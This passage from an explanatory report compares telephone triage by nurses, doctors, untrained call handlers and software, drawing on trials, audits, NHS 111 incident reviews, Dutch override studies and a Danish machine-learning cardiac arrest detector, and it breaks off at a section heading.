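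ESTEEM's results differed from Wiltshire's partly because of what the nurse's call replaced. Half of the calls in Wiltshire's doctors-only sessions ended in telephone advice, so a nurse could take over a conversation that a doctor would otherwise have had. ESTEEM's patients had asked to see a doctor in person, and under usual care many went straight to an appointment, so for them the call was an additional step.

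The two teams also measured different things. The Wiltshire team recorded how each call ended that evening, so a Saturday call in which a nurse reassured a patient counted as work saved even if the patient saw her own doctor on Monday. To check for this, the cost analysis estimated visits to a practice within three days. It found 575 in the nurse arm and 1,069 in the doctors-only arm, which suggests that nurses weren't just postponing the work. But those figures come from only four weeks of night calls, and their plausible ranges overlap. ESTEEM's four weeks of follow-up are better evidence about workload, although its main outcome counts a six-minute phone call the same as a home visit, which is why contacts rose so much while costs stayed the same.

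*Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* later studied practices where patients speak to someone by phone before they get any appointment, and came to a similar conclusion about workload.

Patients in the nurse triage group were also less satisfied than those in the other two groups and found it harder to get prompt care. Twelve practices withdrew after randomization, nearly all before they had started, and ten of those had been assigned to nurse triage.

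### Safety in ESTEEM and the other trials

Eight ESTEEM patients died within seven days of their request: five in the doctor-triage group, two in the nurse-triage group and one in usual care. Independent reviewers linked none of the deaths to the trial. Emergency admissions within a week were also rare, at 69 patients with nurse triage, 59 with doctor triage and 52 with usual care. After adjustment, the odds of admission were 31% higher with nurse triage than with usual care, but the true difference could plausibly range from 17% lower to twice as high. Campbell and colleagues say the trial was too small to settle questions of safety. It also involved less risk than an emergency line, because receptionists were told to exclude anyone seeking emergency care.

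Combining trials adds only a little to the evidence on safety. Chair, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload*, reviewed eight randomized trials with 40,002 participants, more than half of whom were in ESTEEM. None of the trials reported an increase in deaths, emergency visits or admissions, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low for the comparison with standard care. Bunn, Byrne and Kendall (2004), in *Telephone consultation and triage*, had found only two studies that reported deaths.

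The trials show even less about the software. Only one of the eight compared nurses who had a computer algorithm with nurses who did not, and the two groups worked for different services. In the Wiltshire and ESTEEM trials, every nurse who triaged was supposed to have software, so neither trial can show how those nurses would have done without it.

### Recorded calls in Denmark

A trial that counts deaths and admissions can miss errors that do no lasting harm. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors by having doctors listen to 1,294 recorded calls from late 2016.

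Denmark had two out-of-hours systems at the time. In the Central Denmark Region, general practitioners answered the phone themselves, without decision support software. In the Copenhagen region, nurses answered most calls to a medical helpline and had to use the software. Physicians from various specialties answered about a third of the helpline's calls directly, with the option of using the software. The researchers took a random sample of calls from each of the three groups and beeped out identifying details.

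Twenty-four physicians then assessed the calls, with one physician per call. They rated each decision on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage, and the researchers counted the two worst ratings at each end as *clinically relevant*. For under-triage, this includes decisions to send less help than needed that were unlikely to have severe consequences.

| | General practitioners | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
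|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Poor at identifying the problem | 30.3% | 19.9% | 34.1% |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 35.9% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses under-triaged half as often as general practitioners but over-triaged twice as often. In 1,000 calls, that would mean about 36 fewer clinically relevant under-triages and 48 more over-triages. The two kinds of error add up to 12.8% of calls for nurses and 11.6% for general practitioners, so the overall error rates were similar. Greater caution alone could produce this pattern, but it does not explain why the nurses also asked better questions. The software is designed to prompt for essential questions, and the nurses' longer calls gave them time to ask.

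Only about 16 nurse calls and 31 general practitioner calls contained clinically relevant under-triage, so the true reduction in risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 72%. The assessors also judged only what they heard on the calls, and nobody checked what later happened to the patients.

The assessors also tended to give better ratings to clinicians who shared their background, and none of them was a nurse. When the researchers adjusted for this, the nurses' results mostly improved. They could not adjust the assessors' overall impressions, in which nurses scored a median of 6 out of 10 for professional quality and general practitioners scored 7, even though the nurses had done better on most of the specific items.

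The difference in under-triage cannot be attributed to the software alone, because the nurses and general practitioners also differed in education, employer, region and pay. The helpline paid its staff by the hour, while the general practitioners earned a fee for each service. The patients may also have differed, and the researchers had no information about their other illnesses.

The Copenhagen physicians worked for the same helpline as the nurses and also earned an hourly wage. Their under-triage rate was close to the general practitioners', so compulsory software might explain why the nurses under-triaged less. Their over-triage rate was close to the nurses', and something about the helpline might explain why both of its groups over-triaged more than the general practitioners. But these physicians included junior doctors and specialists in fields such as surgery and anaesthesiology, so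 inexperience with everyday illness could explain their results just as well.

### Safe in 97% of calls, or in 46%

Nguyen and colleagues report that a systematic review published in 2011 found out-of-hours telephone triage to be safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of patients with high urgency, but for only 46% in studies of high-risk groups.

The 97% is high because most callers aren't very ill, as with the American call centres' figures. If 50 of 1,000 callers had an emergency, a line that missed 30 of them could still be safe for 97% of callers. The 89% is more useful because it leaves out the callers who were never in danger.

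The drop from 89% to 46% probably reflects which cases the researchers chose. Tests of high-risk calls commonly use simulated patients, people who ring the line and act out a script. Researchers can write every script so that the nurse will find the danger only by asking the right question, whereas many real emergencies are obvious from the caller's first sentence. Difficult scripts are good for finding weaknesses in a service, but scores on them don't estimate how many real emergencies the service misses.

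Studies also disagree about what counts as an error. In Dutch out-of-hours services, nurses judged the urgency of simulated patients correctly in 69% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. A wrong urgency level is not always dangerous, since a patient who should be seen today may come to no harm by waiting until tomorrow. Nguyen and colleagues list eight methods for finding triage errors, from autopsies to malpractice claims, and note that different methods produce very different error rates. Some members of the group worked for companies that make digital triage tools, which look better when human error rates are high, but their caution about comparing the figures is still sensible.

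### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Nurses are given software partly so that a caller gets the same disposition whoever answers. Islam and colleagues found only two studies that measured this directly, and the results were very different.

The English study took place at NHS Direct when its call centres still used four different programs. A researcher presented the same 119 low-urgency cases to one nurse at each of four centres, and each nurse used her own centre's software. The share of cases sent to an emergency department ranged from 22% to 44%, and the share advised to look after themselves at home ranged from 9% to 29%, so the advice a caller received could depend on where she lived.

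Only one nurse used each program, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation came from the software and how much from the nurses. The programs that caught more of the necessary emergency visits also sent more people to emergency care unnecessarily, which suggests that their designers, or the nurses using them, had set different thresholds for caution. How strictly a program controlled the nurse does not seem to explain the difference, since TAS, which let the nurse choose the disposition, and Centramax, which chose it for her, were both among the more cautious.

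The Belgian study tested ten emergency nurses using SALOMON, a new program with 53 protocols. Their urgency levels matched those of an expert panel in 93.4% of cases immediately after training and in 98.5% three to six months later. By then they also chose the same protocol as the panel in 98.7% of cases. So experienced nurses can apply one set of written rules almost identically. The study also called the system very safe, but that does not follow, because nurses who all apply a bad rule correctly will all make the same mistake. In another Belgian study, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, physicians judged telephone operators' advice to real patients and found it correct in only 71% of cases, not urgent enough in 12% and too urgent in 17%.

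Nurses' experience also affects the outcome when they use software. In an analysis of 60,794 NHS Direct calls, nurses with more than 20 years of clinical experience had 41% higher odds of recommending self-care than nurses with less than ten. In a study of calls about children, nurses with paediatric training finished almost two minutes sooner and were nearly twice as likely to resolve a non-urgent problem without referring the child elsewhere. *Nurse telephone triage in out-of-hours GP practice* (Moll van Charante, ter Riet and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of calls nurses close alone varies substantially between Dutch out-of-hours services.

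Some of this variation is deliberate. Several of the programs let nurses choose the protocol and overrule the final disposition, on the theory that software should support professional judgment. A more experienced nurse may be right to send fewer people to hospital, but none of these studies followed the callers to find out, so their results don't show whether the variation reflects good judgment or inconsistency. A service can reduce the variation by giving the person who answers the call fewer decisions to make, as England did when it gave NHS 111's protocol to call handlers with no clinical training.

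## NHS 111: a protocol used by call handlers without clinical training

Most people who answer the phone at NHS 111 have no clinical qualification, unlike the nurses at NHS Direct. These call handlers, known as *health advisors*, read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways, enter the answers and tell the caller the resulting disposition. Of the large services staffed by people, NHS 111 comes closest to a machine that applies written rules without medical judgment, although a clinician still assesses nearly half of the callers.

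### Why England gave up its nurse-led line

NHS 111 was meant to give England one number for urgent problems, with one assessment that the whole health service would accept. Without a shared assessment, a caller might answer one set of questions for a nurse and then another for the ambulance service or an out-of-hours doctor. The designers of NHS Pathways wanted a single assessment to be enough to send an ambulance, book a doctor or keep the person at home.

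Handlers also cost less than nurses and are easier to recruit, so a service that relies on them can grow quickly. In January 2016 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told the House of Commons that 111 was taking 12 million calls a year, three times as many as NHS Direct had taken three years earlier (*William Mead*, Parallel Parliament, 2016). The number reached 19.9 million in the year to March 2026, or about 54,500 a day (*NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26*, NHS England, 2026). The English trials of nurse triage offer little guidance on the switch from nurses to handlers, because only nurses and doctors did the triage in them.

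### From the first question to the disposition

Practice Plus Group (2025), a company that runs 111 services, gives new handlers a six-week course. They sit two written tests, then role-play calls with a trainer, and may resit once. Handlers who pass start taking live calls but must complete further assessments before working independently.

Each call begins with Module 0, which checks for immediate threats to life. If the patient is unconscious, for instance, the program sends at least a "category 2" ambulance, the second-highest priority. In Module 1, the handler identifies the main symptom and chooses a *pathway*, the program's term for a protocol that covers one complaint. On-screen notes explain when to use each pathway. The pathway's questions follow the usual order of urgency and lead to a disposition, which specifies the type of care the patient needs and how soon.

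Suppose a woman rings about her teenage son, who has a headache, has vomited and can't get out of bed. He is conscious and breathing normally, so the handler moves on and picks headache as the main symptom. One question is whether he can carry out his normal activities. He can't, so the handler next asks whether he has a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, which can be a sign of meningitis bacteria in the blood. If he does, the program sends a category 2 ambulance. The handler doesn't need to know what the rash means. Choosing vomiting as the main symptom would have led to the same two questions, which appear in more than 100 pathways, as NHS England (2026) explained in a letter to a coroner.

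A handler who is uneasy is supposed to bring in a clinician, whereas a Schmitt-Thompson nurse who thinks a child sounds very sick can treat that impression as a "yes". NHS England's rules for a "complex call" require the handler to involve a clinician if the caller has given three "not sure" answers, if medicines or medical terms complicate the questions, or if the handler has reached the limits of their understanding. The handler can ask the clinician for advice or make an *early exit*, which means abandoning the questions and transferring the call. Trainers sum this up as "If in doubt, shout." The software licence requires every service to have a clinician available at all times.

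The three-answer rule is useful because a handler can apply it without medical knowledge. It limits how much uncertainty the program may work with, and a reviewer can check from the record whether the handler kept to it. The instruction about the limits of one's understanding is harder to apply, because people who don't know what they are missing may not feel doubt.

Many callers then speak to a clinician, usually a nurse, who often rings them back and triages them again. In 2025/26 clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls. Of the final dispositions, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for an emergency department, 43% for primary care and 9% for self-care. Most of the rest were for dentists and other services.

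People aged five and over can also answer the questions themselves on a website, 111 online (NHS (2020)). Parents of younger children have to phone. The website's questions also come from NHS Pathways, but no handler is involved, so nobody can hear how ill the patient sounds.

### Releases, incidents and audits

NHS England maintains the software, and registered clinicians write all of its questions. An independent group with members from the medical royal colleges oversees the safety of the dispositions. Every 111 phone service in England uses the same core content, so any correction or mistake in it reaches all of them.

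A service that suspects the protocol's questions contributed to harm enters the case in a log that all other services can read. Under NHS England's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process*, the highest priority goes to cases where the risk of death or serious harm is high, the software may be a root cause and the service needs a solution within 24 hours. At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss each entry. If they see a need for change, the team reviews the evidence and considers how a solution would affect call length and waits for ambulances and emergency departments. It then checks the logic, runs test scenarios and has a few services try the new version on live calls before the rest adopt it.

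New versions of NHS Pathways come out about every 12 weeks, compared with once a year for the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2026) describes the changes in release 52.2.0, which services received on 29 June 2026. Call handlers and clinicians must complete training on each release.

Services also audit recorded calls every month. NHS England's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* requires more frequent audits for staff who are inexperienced, work infrequently or have fallen below the minimum standard. Managers can see each handler's average call length and rate of transfers to a clinician. These audits mainly test how well the handler used the software. A handler who follows a pathway with a missing question could pass, so NHS England also relies on the incident log and coroners' reports to find faults in the questions.

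### 98,946 calls that went through triage twice

Many callers speak first to a handler and then to a clinician, so researchers can compare two assessments of the same patient. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) does this for 98,946 calls to three services in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. The handlers used NHS Pathways, and the 253 clinicians used a different program, Odyssey. The researchers linked the calls to hospital records to find out who went to an emergency department or was an inpatient within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment.

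| | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of those who became inpatients | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Two-hour rating: sensitivity for emergency department visits | 78% | 49% |
| Two-hour rating: specificity for emergency department visits | 30% | 87% |
| Six-hour rating: sensitivity for emergency department visits | 93.5% | 80.4% |
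| Six-hour rating: sensitivity for inpatient admission | 94.1% | 81.5% |

The sensitivity and specificity for the two-hour rating can be calculated from the study's counts, and Sexton and colleagues report the other percentages directly. The handlers identified more of the patients who later went to hospital, but they did so by rating 71% of all calls as needing care within two hours. An earlier analysis by the same team found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for about 12%.

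Clinicians removed a net total of about 50,000 calls from the two-hour group. About 5,400 of those patients still went to an emergency department, roughly one for every eight who did not. Many of the 5,400 may still have received good advice, because a patient told to see a clinician within six hours can reasonably go to hospital after that appointment.

The handlers' ratings look less impressive among the sickest patients. Emergency department staff judged that 3,003 of the patients who arrived needed immediate or very urgent care. Handlers had rated 52.5% of these patients as needing care within an hour, but they had given the same rating to 45% of those whom hospital staff judged standard or non-urgent. Clinicians had put 23% of the sickest patients and 15% of the least sick in their top two levels, emergency or care within an hour. They separated the two groups somewhat better, but at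 that threshold they also missed a larger share of the sickest patients.

Clinicians also differed greatly. The researchers looked for patients whom a clinician had rated as needing same-day care or less but who were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. The odds of such a case were about 16 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom, after adjusting for the patient's age, symptoms and other factors. The odds were also 66% higher in calls of under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinicians skipped some of the software's questions. The stage with more medical judgment was more accurate on average, but a patient's result depended heavily on which clinician called back.

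The study cannot show how accurate the whole 111 service is, because it includes only calls that handlers passed to a clinician. It leaves out calls in which the handler sent an ambulance straight away or advised the caller to stay at home without further assessment. Sexton and colleagues cite another study, of adult calls from 2013 to 2017, in which 11% of callers advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of those patients had urgent needs.

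Going to hospital is also a poor test of whether someone needed to go. Emergency departments sent home about two-thirds of the patients in the study who attended, and many of them could probably have gone to an urgent care centre. As with the American children's lines, some patients may have become worse after the call. Others may have gone in about a different problem or followed a clinician's advice to go if a symptom changed. A patient who needed hospital care but stayed at home also counts as a correct non-emergency.

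The advice also affects who attends. Patients heard from the clinician last, so many of those whom a clinician told to go to hospital went, and the study then counted the clinician's rating as accurate. This probably makes the clinicians' precision look better than it was, but it is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The clinicians' urgent group also had twice the share of inpatients, and hospital doctors decide whom to admit. Sexton and colleagues conclude that triage by handlers alone "cannot be recommended", mainly because it would send too many people to emergency care.

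### The death of William Mead

William Mead, aged one, died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014. He had *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after a long chest infection. Family doctors had seen him six times in the preceding months without recognising how serious it was. His mother, Melissa, recalled in an interview reported by The Independent that when she rang 111, the service classed the call as non-urgent and promised to call back within six hours. A doctor rang after three hours, and William died within 12 hours of that conversation.

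NHS England published a root cause analysis in January 2016. Hunt summarised it in the Commons the same day, saying that the program had limited sensitivity to the red flags of sepsis. Heidi Alexander, the shadow health secretary, said, as an example, that it did not cover a fall in body temperature from very high to low. A parent may see this as good news, but in a child with sepsis it can mean that the body is failing. Because the fault was in the script, a handler who asked every question perfectly would still have missed the sign.

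The handler's lack of training caused a different problem, because the handler could hear William's cries but did not know what they meant. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that the analysis suggested a medically trained person would have recognised the cries as distress. Asking about his temperature would not have revealed this.

The handlers' training was also a problem. Hunt said the service trained them not to depart from the script, and the analysis recommended teaching them to probe further, recognise complex calls and bring in a clinician earlier. Even handlers who can't interpret a baby's cry can learn to get a clinician when a baby is very distressed.

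According to Alexander, the analysis found that a doctor or nurse taking the call would probably have seen the need for urgent action. That is plausible, but the family doctors had missed the illness in person, and the doctor who rang back did not prevent the death. Healthcare Leader reported that this doctor could not see the details of William's visits since October. Clinical training would have helped most if the clinician had also heard the crying or known about the earlier visits.

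NHS England (2016) set out its response in May of that year:

| Weakness | Change or plan |
|---|---|
| The script did not cover a child who had turned cold | A new question on whether a "severely ill" baby or toddler has cold hands or feet. A baby under one who is cool, cold or clammy, with no other symptoms on the temperature question, must go to an emergency department within an hour |
| Guidance on confusion differed between age groups | The guidance for ages one to five now matches that for older children, and a "yes" leads to primary care within two hours at the latest |
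| Handlers kept to the script when they should have probed | The regional ambulance service began training handlers to probe and to recognise complex calls |
| Handlers could not interpret some of what they heard | More calls count as complex and go to a clinician, and new clinical hubs are to assess more callers |
| Clinicians could not see earlier visits | Work on sharing records, and a possible opening question about recent contact with the NHS |

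NHS England delayed that spring's release of the software to include the new questions. The repairs in the first two rows suit written rules, because one edit changes the advice at every 111 service. But such repairs have to be exact. The one-hour rule for cold babies covers children under one, so it would not have applied to William, who had reached twelve months, although the question about cold hands and feet would have.

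NHS England also wanted handlers to make sure the caller accepted the disposition as "reasonable" and felt the handler had understood the problem. This gives parents a way to object when the script has missed what worries them, but it works only if the handler acts on the objection.

### When the script contained the right questions

After Oliver Shelley died on 22 July 2024, the coroner raised a different problem, that handlers at 111 and 999, the emergency number, had no sepsis pathway. NHS England replied in July 2026 that questions about sepsis were already spread across many pathways, so the program would screen for it even if the caller had no idea what was wrong. Oliver's symptoms included a rash, vomiting, a headache and a change in behaviour. NHS England wrote that if the handler had chosen any of these as the main problem, the questions would have led to a category 2 ambulance.

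The handler never reached those questions. Oliver's family had said they feared meningitis, and the handler asked a senior colleague, who was not a clinician either, whether there was a pathway for it. NHS Pathways has none, because it sorts symptoms and does not diagnose. The handler could not settle on a main symptom, so put the case in the queue for a clinician.

The script lacked a question in William's case, whereas in Oliver's it had the questions but the handler had to choose a symptom first, which was harder because Oliver had several serious symptoms at once. The family's suspicion was perhaps the most useful information in the call, but the software had no field where the handler could record it. NHS England now says that this suspicion made it more important to involve a clinician early.

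Oliver's case also shows that transferring a call does not by itself make the patient safe. NHS England writes its rules on the assumption that a clinician will be available without delay, and leaves each service to manage any delays. South East Coast Ambulance Service, which investigated the death, has since told staff to involve a clinician earlier when a patient has multiple or unclear symptoms. It has also introduced a system for finding higher-risk patients in the queue.

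### The pandemic line

In March 2020 the government told people with symptoms of COVID-19 to use 111, and the service could answer only about half of its calls. HSSIB's *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, an official safety investigation published in September 2022, describes the separate COVID-19 line the health service set up in just under a week. The new line rapidly recruited nearly 6,000 handlers, who at first worked from a paper booklet.

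The booklet's rules were much simpler than those of NHS Pathways. Callers with neither a cough nor a high temperature needed no further help. The others stayed at home unless they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities, in which case the handler transferred them for further assessment. The booklet didn't include a question about other illnesses, so a man with diabetes and a fever who was still doing some of his usual activities would have stayed at home. The main 111 service had a rule that patients with conditions such as diabetes should speak to a clinician, but some never spoke to one.

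The investigators examined the cases of four men who died, three of whom had diabetes. Vincenzo, aged 62, and his family rang nine times in ten days and got through three times. All three calls went to the main service, although the family were sure they had selected the COVID-19 option. Ali, aged 66, or his wife on his behalf, rang three times. On the third call, the handler's questions led to a recommendation for an ambulance under the written rules, subject to a clinician's approval. The clinician decided instead that Ali could stay at home, and he collapsed and died later that day.

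The investigators chose these cases from groups of families with concerns about the service, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happened. Nobody could establish the rate from recordings either. One of Vincenzo's calls went to an extension with no recording set up, and the investigators received no recordings from the separate COVID-19 line. Written rules are easier to audit than judgment only if the service records what the caller said and which answer the handler entered.

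### AI in and around 111

London's 111 line uses an automated voice system with language processing to sort callers before they reach a person, according to Health Innovation Network's *The Digital Transformation of Integrated Urgent Care in London (NHS 111)*. South East Coast Ambulance Service has tested an AI program that writes up notes after telephone assessments, which the clinician must check and approve. The program does not choose the disposition (*AI pilot aims to improve efficiency and patient care*).

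In July 2026 NHS England announced that it would speed up the introduction of an AI triage tool in the NHS App, which is separate from the 111 phone line. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then directs the patient to a service such as a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department, or passes the information to clinicians who set priorities. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and to be available to all users of the app by April 2028, according to *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. The announcement does not make clear how much the tool's advice depends on written rules and how much on a model's learned judgment.

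The evidence so far comes from one group of family doctors in Sussex, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool or whether it reduced the practice's total work, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*. Shorter queues are good for patients, but they don't show that the tool can recognise sepsis in a child.

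## Overruling the protocol: stroke calls in the Netherlands and cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A call handler at NHS 111 who doubts the software's disposition is supposed to bring in a clinician. A Dutch triage nurse can change it without one, and Dutch nurses did so in 43% of calls about possible strokes. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether people who depart from a rule usually improve on it, and most of their results favour the rule.

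### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16%.

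One reason is that a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, while a person may weigh them differently after a long shift or a frightening case.

Meehl allowed for an exception. In his example, a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will see a film tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so a sensible person would set it aside and predict that he will stay at home.

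The exception is narrow because a broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive by itself. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker, and an expert who overrules it in every third case is relying on ordinary judgment again. There is also little evidence on how real overrides turn out. *Betting Against the Odds*, a paper on risk assessment of convicted offenders, describes the override as important but largely understudied.

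Meehl's result doesn't transfer directly to telephone triage. The formulas in his studies mostly took their weights from the outcomes of past cases, but committees of experts write most triage protocols. A nurse also hears things that the protocol may give her no place to enter, such as fear in a caller's voice. To find out whether she should follow the protocol or her own impression, researchers have to compare both with what was actually wrong with the patient.

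### Stroke calls in Utrecht

Dutch out-of-hours services have used the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) since 2011. An expert panel assembled it from Dutch telephone guidelines and the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments use to assess patients in person. The nurse first checks for an immediate threat to life. If there is none, she picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the answers to a series of questions. The software then produces an urgency level. U1 means an ambulance within 15 minutes, U2 help within an hour, U3 within three hours, U4 within a day and U5 telephone advice. The nurse can raise or lower the level, often after consulting the supervising general practitioner.

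Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, studied 1,269 calls to nine services around Utrecht between 2014 and 2016. All the patients had symptoms suggesting a stroke or a *transient ischaemic attack* (TIA), a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The researchers listened to the recordings and asked the patients' own doctors for the final diagnosis. More than half, 696, had had a TIA, a stroke or another life-threatening event such as meningitis.

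The software gave 72% of the 696 seriously ill patients an adequate urgency. The nurses overruled it in 541 of the 1,269 calls, raising the urgency in 364 and lowering it in 177. Their changes increased the share of seriously ill patients with an adequate urgency to 86%, which is nearly 100 more patients. They also reduced specificity from 48% to 40%, which is about 45 more false alarms.

Erkelens and colleagues conclude that overruling seems to make triage safer "without compromising efficiency", because the plausible ranges for the two specificities overlap. That reasoning is weak, because an eight-point fall in specificity would be unlikely to arise by chance even if the two figures came from separate groups of patients, and they come from the same calls. The overrides did reduce efficiency somewhat, but one extra false alarm for every two extra serious cases caught is a very good trade-off.

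The Dutch nurses and their supervisors must have known something about the patients that the software did not use. Caution alone could explain the pattern among the Danish nurses, but it does not explain the Dutch results. If the Dutch nurses had upgraded a random half of the software's low-urgency patients, they would have caught half of the missed cases, as they actually did. But they would also have upgraded half of the low-urgency patients with nothing serious, and specificity would have dropped from 48% to 24%. It dropped only to 40%.

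The scoring exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The study treated help within three hours (U3) as adequate for a TIA or minor stroke but, judging by its counts, did not treat it as a false alarm for a patient with nothing serious. A nurse who moved every U4 patient to U3 would therefore have raised sensitivity with no apparent loss of specificity.

### Chest pain and shortness of breath

The same research group studied two other complaints, and *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for all three.

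| | Possible stroke or TIA | Chest discomfort | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,269 | 2,023 | 1,833 |
| Share with a serious illness | 55% | 14% | 17% |
| Share of urgencies overruled | 43% | 13% | 30% |
| Share of overrides that raised the urgency | 67% | 83% | 41% |
| Sensitivity of the software alone | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| Sensitivity after overrides | 86% | 86% | 54% |
| Specificity of the software alone | 48% | 43% | 61% |
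| Specificity after overrides | 40% | 34% | 65% |

The pattern for chest discomfort resembles that for stroke, although only help within an hour counted as adequate. The overrides again caught about half of the cases the software had underrated, but this time they caused roughly four extra false alarms for each extra serious case they caught, mainly because far fewer of the callers were seriously ill. Upgrading calls at random would have caused even more false alarms for each serious case caught.

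For shortness of breath, by contrast, nurses lowered the urgency more often (325 calls) than they raised it (228). The final urgencies produced 63 fewer false alarms than the software's but missed 140 of the 305 serious cases, compared with 135 for the software. That difference of five patients could easily be chance. The larger problem is that the software underrated 44% of the seriously ill patients, and the overrides did not reduce that share.

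Spek and colleagues suggest that fear explains part of the difference. Missed heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths are the most common disasters at these services, so nurses may be quicker to upgrade a caller with chest pain. They probably also know that stroke symptoms often turn out to be serious. Breathlessness has many harmless causes, and mild COVID-19 was the most common diagnosis during the study, which ran from September 2020 to August 2021. The pandemic is unlikely to be the main explanation, however, because accuracy was similar in earlier calls about breathlessness.

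Nurses therefore seem more willing to overrule the protocol for illnesses they have learned to fear. Their overrides are valuable for those illnesses, but offer less protection against dangerous illnesses that nurses usually see in a harmless form.

### Broken legs or a weak formula

The nurses changed 43% of urgency levels, which is too many to explain by rare facts like the professor's broken leg. Overrides this common and this useful suggest a fault in the formula itself.

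Experts chose the NTS chest pain questions by consensus, and nobody validated them before the services began using them, according to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*. The study tested two short scores that add up points for features of the patient and the pain. Both outperformed the current protocol, with fewer unnecessary referrals and a similar number of missed major events. A score can combine several weak signs, which is hard to do with a list of questions in order of urgency. So Meehl may be right about chest pain after all, provided the formula comes from patient data. Erkelens and colleagues also recommend statistical models to find out which triage questions help.

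*Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020) reports interviews with 24 Dutch triage nurses who listened to recordings of their own calls about possible heart problems. They said they drew on tone of voice and audible breathlessness, and formed a mental picture of the patient. When the software disagreed with their assessment, some overruled it, some complied and some passed the decision to the doctor. Others worked around it less openly by "tinkering", adjusting what they entered until the software produced the urgency they wanted.

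A nurse may think a man's pain sounds worse than the "moderate" he reports. She can leave "moderate" in the record and raise the urgency from U3 to U2, or she can enter "severe" and let the software produce U2. The man gets the same care either way, but the second record makes it look as if he reported severe pain and she followed the protocol.

Tinkering also makes the Dutch comparisons harder to interpret. The figures for "the software alone" come from software that nurses operated, so some of its urgencies may have been the nurses' own. If tinkering mostly raised urgency, the unassisted NTS would have missed even more serious cases than the figures suggest. The nurse's choice of main complaint matters too, as it does with the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. In the stroke study, nurses chose "neurological deficit" in 64% of calls, and 27% of those patients got a low urgency. When they chose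 "dizziness", 81% did. Some of the dizzy patients had harmless ear problems, so the difference doesn't prove that the choices were wrong.

### A model that listens for cardiac arrest

In Copenhagen the positions were reversed. Dispatchers made the decision, and a learned model told them when it disagreed.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's best chance is a bystander who starts chest compressions at once. The dispatcher on Denmark's emergency number, 112, has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description and explain what to do. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) trained a model on recordings of such calls. A neural network transcribes the speech, and every second a classifier estimates the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. An alert appears once the probability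 passes a set threshold.

On past calls, the model recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers, and it was faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3% compared with 98.8%. Because arrests are rare, only about one in five of the model's alerts was correct, compared with one in three of the dispatchers' suspicions.

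*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of whether dispatchers did better with the model's help. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a suspected arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers who saw it could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls that the national cardiac arrest registry confirmed as arrests.

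| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2 min 31 s | 2 min 29 s |

Chance could explain all of these differences. The result for recognition is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven percentage points, so the trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. Still, although the model performed as well on live calls as on old ones, its alerts hardly changed what dispatchers did.

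### Why a better detector changed so little

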